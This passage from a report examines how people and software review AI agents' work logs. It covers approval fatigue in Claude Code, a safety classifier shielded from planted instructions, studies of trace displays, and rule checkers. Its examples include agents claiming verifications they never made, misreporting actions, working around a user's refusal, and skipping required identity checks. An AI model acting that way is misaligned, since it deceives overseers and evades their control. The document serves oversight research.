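Another approach is to train software on officers' past decisions. Aziz Boxwala and colleagues did this in *Using Statistical and Machine Learning to Help Institutions Detect Suspicious Access to Electronic Health Records* (2011). Privacy officers marked 1,291 accesses as suspicious or appropriate, and the researchers treated their verdicts as the correct answers for two statistical models. Given a random suspicious access and a random appropriate one, one model ranked the suspicious access higher 91% of the time and the other did so 95% of the time.

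The models were also tested on 58 accesses that ordinary investigations had separately confirmed as improper. One flagged 76% and the other 79%, while a simpler comparison method flagged none. Because all 58 were improper, this test couldn't measure false alarms.

These are good results for the software, but they don't measure how accurate the officers were. In the first test, a model scored well by agreeing with the officers, even where they were wrong. The 58 confirmed cases are stronger evidence because each had gone through a full investigation. But they were violations that the hospital's existing methods had found, and the ones it missed may look different.

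A follow-up study, *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013), used an expanded version of the same data, from two Boston hospitals. Officers had labelled 1,504 of the 34.1 million accesses in six months, or about one in 23,000. About an eighth of the labelled accesses were violations. Officers analyse each case at length, so they can generally handle no more than a few hundred in a review period.

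The officers also tended to choose conspicuous cases. Menon and colleagues found that for every employee in the data, either all the labelled accesses were violations or none were. The officers had identified suspicious employees and then randomly sampled each one's accesses. This is a natural way to investigate people, but it meant that a model could score perfectly by memorising which employees were guilty, so Menon and colleagues had to remove the identities before testing their method.

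A company could easily make the same mistake with agents. If its officers distrust the agent that failed in March, they may pull a batch of its runs and mark them all as faulty. A filter trained on those labels will learn to recognise that agent. The company would get more useful labels if it chose the runs itself and hid which agent produced them.

Progress since then has been slow. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (2026) still describes tests on real audit logs as rare. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists the weaknesses of the early research as too little context in the logs, a focus on single healthcare providers and a lack of validated measures.

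### Money-laundering alerts

Banks use software that raises an alert when a customer's transactions look unusual, for example when someone makes several cash deposits just below the amount that the bank must report. An analyst then considers what the bank knows about the customer. Regular cash deposits make sense for a restaurant but not for a consultancy whose clients pay by transfer. If the analyst finds no convincing explanation for the transactions, the bank sends the authorities a suspicious activity report.

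The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. If that share held across all 19, law enforcement followed up once for roughly every 600 alerts. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated about 10% of such reports further.

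These figures show how much of the work produces no result, but they aren't false-alarm rates, because the police may ignore a report about a real criminal if they have no time or can't prove the case. The trade group also has an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful. Banks seldom learn what happened to the customers they report, so their analysts get little of the feedback that would help them improve.

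Fear of punishment leads banks to file more reports. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Előd Takáts, 2011) models a bank that is fined if it fails to report a criminal transaction. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions it finds less suspicious, until in the extreme case it reports everything. The authorities then have all the transactions but lose the useful part of a report, which is the bank's opinion of which ones matter.

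The largest failures can happen in transactions that no analyst reviews. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 to charges that included conspiracy to commit money laundering. According to the US Department of Justice, the bank's automatic monitoring had left out about 92% of its transaction volume for more than six years, and three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Some employees had recognised the laundering without an alert but didn't stop it. After one network bought more than $1 million in bank cheques with cash in a single day, an employee asked how this was not money laundering, and a colleague replied that it was.

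### Auditors outside their own industry

Audit firms have long reviewed records of other people's work. Junior auditors record what they checked and found in files called workpapers. A more experienced auditor, known as a senior, reviews the workpapers, and then a manager does. Researchers can plant errors in a set of workpapers and count how many each reviewer finds, which the studies of privacy officers don't measure.

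In *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) tested auditors specialising in banking or health care on work from their own industry or the other one. Auditors found more of the planted errors in their own industry. All were trained auditors, so general skill in reviewing didn't make up for unfamiliarity with the business.

By that standard, an engineer who reviews an accounts-payable agent is working outside their industry, while the compliance officer is working inside it, at least until the trace involves database fields and tool permissions. The experiment didn't cover that situation, because the bank's and the hospital's workpapers had the same format and only the business differed.

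The study also suggests that paired reviewers should have different skills. Owhoso and colleagues combined the results of seniors and managers who had worked separately. The seniors found more mechanical errors, such as faulty arithmetic, while the managers were better at finding conceptual ones, such as an unsuitable test. An officer and a system administrator would probably also miss different faults, unlike two officers with the same training.

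Each reviewer should check the whole record rather than part of it. The Journal of Accountancy describes an experiment in which 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm reviewed invented workpapers. Those who did a specialised review took longer on average and made more errors than those who reviewed everything. The journal advised that seniors and managers both do the full review. For an agent's run, the officer and the administrator would each read the whole trace and then compare notes. This doubles the reading time, so it makes sense only for runs where a fault would be expensive.

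### An agent in place of the employee

Privacy officers and money-laundering analysts are experienced at judging whether an action had a legitimate purpose. That skill applies directly when an agent reads private messages it doesn't need or pays a supplier nobody has verified. It is much less useful when the agent was allowed to do the task but did it badly. A privacy officer who checks why a doctor opened a file doesn't check whether the doctor prescribed the right dose. Similarly, if an agent opens a spreadsheet for a good reason but invents the result of a calculation, a reviewer who checks only the purpose will approve the run.

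Purpose is also easier to judge when the rule is clear. Reviewers can usually answer "Was this access necessary for your job?" or "Did someone phone the supplier?" But an instruction like "clear the supplier inbox" doesn't specify whether the agent may delete old messages. The company has to settle that before the review starts, because otherwise two careful officers could reach opposite verdicts on the same run.

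The hospital systems work because they show the necessary context next to the log. An access log contains little more than a time, an employee, a patient and a code for the action. The reason for the access comes from appointments or personnel files, which were mostly written by people other than the employee under review. In an agent's trace, however, the agent itself wrote much of what looks like context.

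Compliance officers also depend on people who can explain the activity they review. For example, the privacy office at UNC Health can ask a supervisor whether a nurse had a reason to open a file. For an agent, the closest equivalents to that supervisor are the person who assigned the task and the administrator who knows the agent's tools. Officers can also question the agent, but they should check its reply against the records.

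Hospital review works partly by deterring employees. The HIPAA Journal reports on a study at a large academic medical centre whose monitoring software flagged 444 cases of unauthorised access in seven months. About half of the employees involved received a warning email, and 2% of them did it again, compared with 40% of those who received no email. A hospital can therefore prevent many violations it would never have caught, because staff know that somebody is looking. A warning email to an accounts-payable agent has no such effect on its next run unless someone also changes its instructions or permissions. The officer who finds the missing call-back therefore needs a way to get the payment system changed. A privacy office used to working with supervisors and the personnel department may have no contact with the engineers who could change it.

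## How people oversee deployed agents at work

Most people who oversee AI agents at work today gave the agent its task and want the result. They do much of their checking before each action, when the agent stops, shows a proposed command or file change, and waits for them to allow or deny it. A hospital privacy officer, by contrast, reviews a colleague's access to records afterward and has no stake in it.

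Someone approving an agent's action sees only one request but can still prevent harm, while someone reading a trace sees the whole run, including what the agent left out, but usually too late to stop it. In the accounts-payable run, a manager asked to approve step 6 would see a routine request to replace an account number, with no sign that the phone call was missing. Most published data on deployed agents concern approval, and most come from programmers, so they are only indirect evidence about compliance officers who read traces.

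### How often people approve

The most usage data comes from Anthropic, the AI company that sells Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%. The rise could come from users being less careful, a better-behaved agent or a different mix of requests, and the articles don't distinguish between these explanations.

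Many users no longer see every permission request. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble.

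That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of it. An agent that never pauses for approval gives its user more opportunity to interrupt. People also interrupt for many reasons. In Anthropic's classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The same study looked at nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, about half of them for software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, which are harder to check. Anthropic's own model estimated these figures and had no access to what happened later in customers' systems, so the study could have counted an agent as unsupervised even if a compliance officer read its traces every week.

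### What a 97% approval rate proves

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests may be harmless. If *b* is the share of requests that are dangerous, and *D* and *F* are the detection and false-alarm rates as before, then

approval rate = 1 − (*b* × *D* + (1 − *b*) × *F*)

Very different reviewers can produce the same result. These three are invented:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests | Approval rate | Dangerous requests caught |
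|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the dangerous ones | 3% | 97% | All |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 0.1% | 97% | 3% |
| Refuses exactly the dangerous ones | 0.1% | 99.9% | All |

When dangerous actions are rare, a perfect reviewer approves almost every action. A manager who sees a 97% approval rate therefore can't tell from it whether the reviewers are good, and a target such as "reject at least 5%" would only produce more false alarms.

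Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, which shows that they don't approve everything. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how closely people read permission requests. Measuring that would require planting faults in the requests and checking whether people catch them.

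### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier, an AI model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

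People added very little to the classifier. They refused 6 of the 116 commands it let through, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A human check after an automatic one adds less than its detection rate suggests if both miss the same things.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when each tester would see a dangerous command. If people who clicked quickly reached 50 requests more often, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

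The laypeople in Yan's experiment caught more than four times as large a share of faults as Anthropic's testers did, but excessive actions were common in that experiment and supervising was the participants' only task. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command while busy with something else. A compliance officer who approves payments full time would be able to focus on supervising, as Yan's participants were, but would see faults about as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, or more rarely.

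The 13.6% figure calls for some caution because Anthropic published it to justify making the classifier the default for several paid plans, the testers' own files were not at risk, and the article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an outside programmer commenting on the study, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that it resists planted instructions.

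Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so the comparison is less reliable than the experiment.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive tool results, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic included both, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. In the Norvale run, its input would include the call-back rule and then a change of account with no phone call in between, but not the agent's assurance that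 the bank status was verified. An officer could similarly read the instructions and actions in a trace before the agent's explanations, although Anthropic's result concerns a model and may not hold for people.

An early version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. A non-specialist who knows what the organisation wants may judge such cases better than the classifier.

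### What software practitioners say they do

Usage data record clicks but not what people read before clicking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. They recruited through professional contacts and social media, and more than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The questions about permissions and oversight went to 107 of them, who could choose several answers:

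| How they oversee an agent | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop it while it works | 69% |
| Check the result at the end | 52% |
| Set limits before it starts | 51% |
| Let it run with little monitoring | 40% |
| Review its changes step by step | 31% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26% |

People probably overstate their own care. While 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 48% said they read the requests carefully; 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they read nothing and shipped the work if it passed a test.

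People face the same limits when they review the record afterwards. Two thirds of the survey respondents said they checked the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of actions, but 42% sometimes cut this short or skipped it because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee found the operation history difficult to validate, and another recalled the reasoning disappearing once the final answer arrived. Each is a single report, but the survey results are consistent with them. Although 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, 63% had doubted whether an agent was taking the actions it claimed. These people work with software for a living, so programmers may also struggle to verify an agent's history that a compliance officer finds hard to verify.

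An agent that is refused permission may pursue the same goal another way. One interviewee denied several requests while fixing a program, after which the agent stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that agents normally look for alternatives when a user blocks an action, and that this is often useful. But if a manager refuses to let the accounts-payable agent change Norvale's account, the agent might create a second supplier record with the new number. An officer could spot this only if the trace showed the refusal alongside the actions that followed. In such cases, combining approval with later review works better than using either alone.

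### A laboratory that examines finished runs

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports the closest fieldwork to trace review. Biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory tested agents on ordinary research tasks, and Passi and Singh observed how the team examined outputs and logs after each run.

One task used videos of fruit flies under a small light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and off, then average the results across the group. Its answer fell within the accepted range, so an automatic check would have passed it. But when the team looked at the agent's method, they found that it had used a single fly, which happened to move at about the average speed, to stand in for all the others.

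A biologist who knows the rule "compute per fly, then average" can see what is wrong with this method, once somebody has worked out what the agent did. The accounts-payable equivalent is an agent that skips the call-back when Norvale really has changed banks. The money reaches the right supplier, so a review that starts from complaints and losses would never find this run, even though the next email announcing a bank change may come from a fraudster.

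Spotting a second fault takes knowledge of programming more than of flies. Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. This test is quick and sensible, but it can miss an error that arises when data pass between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. An agent that overlooks the difference attaches every label to the wrong video frame, but the code still runs and the plot still shows the legs alternating.

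Passi and Singh report cases rather than a detection rate, and their team was looking for faults in tasks it had designed itself. An ordinary user has less time and no expected answer to check against. Even a simple question can produce a long log. In one of their examples, five agents had to name the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

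Members of the laboratory also argued over how detailed the agent's instructions should be. Sparse instructions left the agent to choose its own method, which exposed its assumptions, while writing detailed ones meant doing part of the scientific work for it. For a company, the level of detail also affects the review, because an officer can hold an agent to a method only if someone has written it down.

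### Whether oversight wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes beyond approval fatigue and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer": people who supervise agents for long enough lose the skills and judgement that supervision needs. Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial plants, and the paper adds a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. Tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, so agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful checking even less likely.

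Nobody has yet demonstrated this loop in a deployed agent, though it is a reasonable worry. The evidence that people's skills suffer lasting damage is also indirect, and includes programmers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but this is consistent with fatigue, and they might have recovered after a rest.

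Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often partway through a long plan. This difference makes supervision harder to learn, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn it. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but argue that no display can make a shift less exhausting or give reviewers expertise they lack.

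Their remedies include planting errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend longer on more complex runs, because someone who spends the same two minutes on every run has probably stopped reading. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may game the measure. A reviewer who knows about the timer can leave the trace open without reading it.

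Another of their proposals is that the reviewer shouldn't benefit from approving the work. The programmers in these studies wanted their code finished, and every refusal delayed it. Compliance officers fit this proposal better because they don't need invoice 2291 to go out by Friday, unless the company also judges them by how quickly payments clear.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a staged form of oversight with experts in the work rather than in the software. In October 2026 an AI from the company Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions there. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, physicians review its work in three stages:

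1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, they check a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a missed error can do. The Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement. No results seem to be public yet.

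Since early 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions for chronic conditions in a Utah pilot. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the pilot's stages are 250 patients with review in real time and 1,000 with review afterwards. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician disagreed, a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

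The sample was small, and the 97% figure comes from a one-sided procedure. A second physician checked the first one's refusals and sided with the AI in about two thirds of them, but the published description mentions no second check of the approvals. Rechecking only the refusals can raise the AI's score but never lower it, and a harmful renewal that a tired physician approved would still count as agreement. Physicians could correct for this by also rechecking some approvals without knowing the first verdict.

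The number of cases in each stage also matters. Suppose a company copied the Nolla design for changes to suppliers' bank details, which had a fault rate of 2% in the invented month. If its reviewer catches 40% of faults, there is a 45% chance that the reviewer would catch none in the first 100 runs, and the company might relax its checks without good reason. After 500 runs the chance falls to about 2%, but at a fault rate of 0.2% it is still 67%. A company should therefore plant some faults in the first stage before treating a record with no catches as grounds for moving to the second.

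### Regulators who doubt the human in the loop

Regulators disagree about how much to rely on human checks. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had questioned the use of these checks. They suggested that it matters more for someone to retain overall accountability.

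Utah's officials gave human review much more weight. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot and urged the state to suspend it, in a letter signed by 11 of the board's 14 members. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, arguing in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every renewal. The state also relied on rules that bar the AI from handling controlled substances or changing a treatment and require it to pass complicated cases to a physician. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

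The two positions are fairly close. Utah requires a physician's approval only at the start and plans to replace it with sampling once the AI has proved safe. An accountable executive at a bank could decide to require human approval for the riskiest payments. The two positions differ on what a regulator should accept as evidence of control, and Anthropic's test gives sceptics a good reason to want more than a record of approvals.

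Accountability helps find faults only indirectly, by giving a senior person a reason to pay for checks that work, and only if the responsibility stays with that person. Passi and Singh warn that it often passes down to whoever clicked "approve", who is then blamed for a system they didn't design and had no practical way to supervise. They recommend that organisations decide in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its access to other systems, inspect its traces and demand a rerun. If the compliance officer who signs off Norvale's payment has none of these powers, the signature mostly shields the people who do have them from blame.

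## Tests of summaries and displays for long agent records

Because many traces are long, software often shows the reviewer a summary first. The officer who signs off Norvale's payment may read only that summary, which could be "Updated supplier record and paid invoice". Both statements are true, and neither gives the officer a reason to open the trace.

This line obscures the risk by omitting the new account number, the €48,200 and the email that prompted the change. It also merges different kinds of step, since "updated supplier record" would describe a corrected postcode equally well. A longer version might copy "new bank details verified" from the agent's closing message and so present the agent's own account as fact. The line also doesn't mention that nobody made the phone call. Even a careful summary could leave this out, because the trace has no step recording it.

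If a reviewer reads only the summary, the detection rate is

*D* = *s* × *r*

where *s* is the share of faulty runs whose summary still contains a sign of the fault, and *r* is the share of those signs that the reviewer recognises. If *s* is 80% and *r* is 50%, the reviewer catches 40% of faulty runs. A clearer layout can raise *r*, but it can't restore what the summary left out. For that, the reviewer has to open the trace or another record.

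### Three studies of one agent's display

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by a team mainly from Microsoft Research, reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were already familiar with AI agents. They were probably more comfortable with the software than a compliance officer would be. The tasks were everyday ones, so knowing a company's rules would not have helped.

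In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using the agent's normal display, which lists every action under short summaries. They could step in at any time. Even so, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes ended with a wrong result, as did 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

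The simplest task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and only one of nine attempts failed. That participant had also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Because the log was wrong, the participant could have caught the error only by checking the cart.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

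- A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A short text with citations let people click on a claim to see the matching screenshot.
- A checklist showed which requirements the answer had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants judged finished runs and could always open the full trace. The paper gives percentages, which fit the counts below.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
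|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 9.0 minutes |

The checklist looks much better than the flowchart, but the difference on wrong answers is only six judgements. Each kind of summary had its own three tasks, so the checklist may have had easier errors. People who used the checklist also took longer and opened the original trace more often (eight times, against four for the flowchart and two for the citations), which could explain some of the gain. For some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgement, and one of the researchers decided which tasks only after running the study.

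The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because most runs look reasonable at that level of detail. The Norvale run would become "look up supplier, update record, pay invoice", and so would a sound run. Several participants praised the list of assumptions, and one ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find.

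### More confidence in the same mistakes

The third study tested a new display that combined the most promising features. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it. Each requirement and assumption linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four runs with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary one. They had about five minutes for each run and could freely use a web browser. Half of the answers were wrong.

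Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The paper's confidence averages make it possible to work out where those two extra judgements came from:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
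| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display didn't increase the share of errors participants caught, which stayed at 54%, but they found errors faster and stopped rejecting right answers.

The change in confidence could do harm. With the ordinary display, people who wrongly accepted an answer were noticeably less sure than people who rightly accepted one, so a company could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. That difference disappeared with the new display.

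The researchers suspected that incorrect ticks had raised participants' confidence, but they changed several features at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of the ticks. They added the ticks by hand based on the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick even when the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement. This is realistic, because software that trusts the trace would make the same mistake. For the Norvale run, it would put a tick beside "bank details verified".

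With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a moderate improvement or decline in accuracy. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.52 standard deviations worse to 0.94 better. The display may perform worse with automatic annotations than with the hand-made ones tested, because software would add its own errors. Participants could also redo the tasks in the browser, which may have reduced any difference in results between the two displays.

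### Finding a fact and judging a run

Some displays have had better results, but on an easier task. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested *AgentGUI*, a display that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, and shows how long each part of the run took. Eight volunteers viewed two traces, one in AgentGUI and one in an older display, and answered questions such as which files the agent had produced and what it had spent its time on.

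Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the older display. One score of 50% with the older display contributed to the accuracy gap. Participants also had guidance on where to find the relevant information, which a reviewer looking for an unknown fault doesn't have.

The volunteers in the AgentGUI study did not have to decide whether a run was sound. An officer could correctly answer "Which account received the €48,200?" and "What did the supplier file show?" without noticing that nobody had made a call. Quick, accurate answers are useful once the officer has a suspicion to check, but the study doesn't show that the display would prompt one.

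In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied much longer runs, in which agents spent an average of 84 minutes on research and produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. Atlas displays each run as a tree, with branches for the options the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Fourteen researchers reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a file viewer.

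Participants' median rating of how well they understood the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace, and 13 of the 14 reported a lower workload with Atlas. The ordinary workspace contained the same information about rejected options, but participants struggled to find it in the agent's long commentary. Better layout may raise *r* even when the record stays the same. But these results are all self-reported. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't establish that checking became more accurate, and the Microsoft Research results show how far confidence and accuracy can diverge.

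*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), a study of web agents, included the participants most like compliance officers. Half of the 14 participants came from outside computing, including three from business or economics and two from law. Eight of the 14 had never used the agent mode of an AI tool.

HANSEL is based on the observation that most of a trace isn't needed to check the answer. In 96 web-browsing runs, agents took 12.3 steps on average, but a reviewer needed only 3.1 of them to verify the result. The rest included failed attempts, scrolling and blocked pages. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages the answer depended on. It then opens them as working web pages, with the agent's filters and searches in place and the relevant parts highlighted in red.

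Participants did eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with a display of the agent's answer and links to its sources. They could see the full list of steps in both. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, a different city. In HANSEL, the user could see the wrong location and correct it on the page.

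Participants succeeded on 19 of 28 wrong answers with HANSEL (67.9%) and 17 of 28 without it (60.7%). The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. On tasks they got right, they took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it. As in the Microsoft Research study, people worked faster and felt much surer, but may not have caught more errors. Some checked that the agent had taken the expected actions but not whether those actions were correct.

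The study shows that a group with mixed backgrounds can correct many mistakes in ordinary web tasks, where the evidence is a page anyone can read. It doesn't break down the results by background, so it can't show whether the law and business participants did worse than the engineers.

HANSEL's selection of pages also limits what a reviewer can find. It missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. If a missing page contains the only sign of a fault, the reviewer won't see that sign without opening the full trace. About 16% of the passages HANSEL highlighted were irrelevant or not visible on the page, in some cases because the model had treated its own reasoning as page content. A compliance team would also need stored copies of the pages, because a live supplier record may have changed since the run.

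### Software that tests a trace against the rules

Instead of making the trace easier to read, a company can have software check it first. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present AgentPex, which works in three stages:

1. It converts the trace into a standard format containing the agent's instructions, the available tools and all the messages.
2. A language model extracts rules from the instructions, such as "verify the customer's identity before changing the account". It also predicts which steps the task should require.
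3. The model compares the trace with the rules and the predicted plan, and gives scores out of 100 with reasons.

Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 simulated customer-service runs. In one, an airline customer with seven bookings wanted the agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and got a perfect score on the standard test, but AgentPex gave it 85. AgentPex flagged four subjective or overly polite phrases and four messages that combined text with a tool call. The only problem it flagged that an officer would care about was that the agent never looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations.

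Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, achieved a perfect result in 58 runs, but 48 of them (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. The mixture of serious and trivial findings explains this high rate. The most common violation across all of the model's runs was combining text with a tool call, which usually does no harm. If a company's agents behaved similarly and every violation raised an alert, more than 8,000 of every 10,000 runs would be flagged. Sharma and colleagues warn of alert fatigue and suggest ranking violations by severity and merging duplicates.

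The same method also found important faults. OpenAI's o4-mini, another older model, seven times changed customers' accounts without the required identity check. The three models in the test looked much alike when judged only by how often they completed the task.

There is little evidence on how often AgentPex makes errors. People checked 13 of its flags and found no false ones, but with a sample that small, the true share of false flags could still be about 20%. They checked only two cases where it had found no violation, which is far too few to estimate how many it misses. When Sharma and colleagues used one of its scores to predict which runs had failed, they correctly identified 48% of the failures. A failed run scored worse than a successful one with probability 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. A run can fail without breaking a visible rule, so these results don't directly measure how well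 AgentPex detects violations.

The software is cheap enough to run on every trace. Checking each one cost about two cents and took a little over two minutes, so checking a month of 10,000 runs would cost about $190, not counting the cost of extracting the rules. One reviewer would need 833 hours to read the same runs at five minutes each. A rule checker can help an officer decide what to read, like the hospital software that looks for a reason behind each access.

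AgentPex would probably detect the missing call-back in the Norvale run, because the company put the rule in the agent's instructions. It extracts only rules stated explicitly in the instructions, so it would not check for the call-back if the rule appeared only in the staff handbook. It also relies on the trace alone, so a false call note could cause it to miss the problem unless the company adds an automatic search of the phone log.

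A checker that looks only at the result would do worse on this run. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a model that checks whether the final state of a computer screen matches the task. It agreed with human judges on 87 of 100 runs. But Norvale's invoice is paid and its record updated, so such a check would probably pass the run. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) calls required steps that an agent never took "unfulfilled obligations" and treats them separately from unsafe actions.

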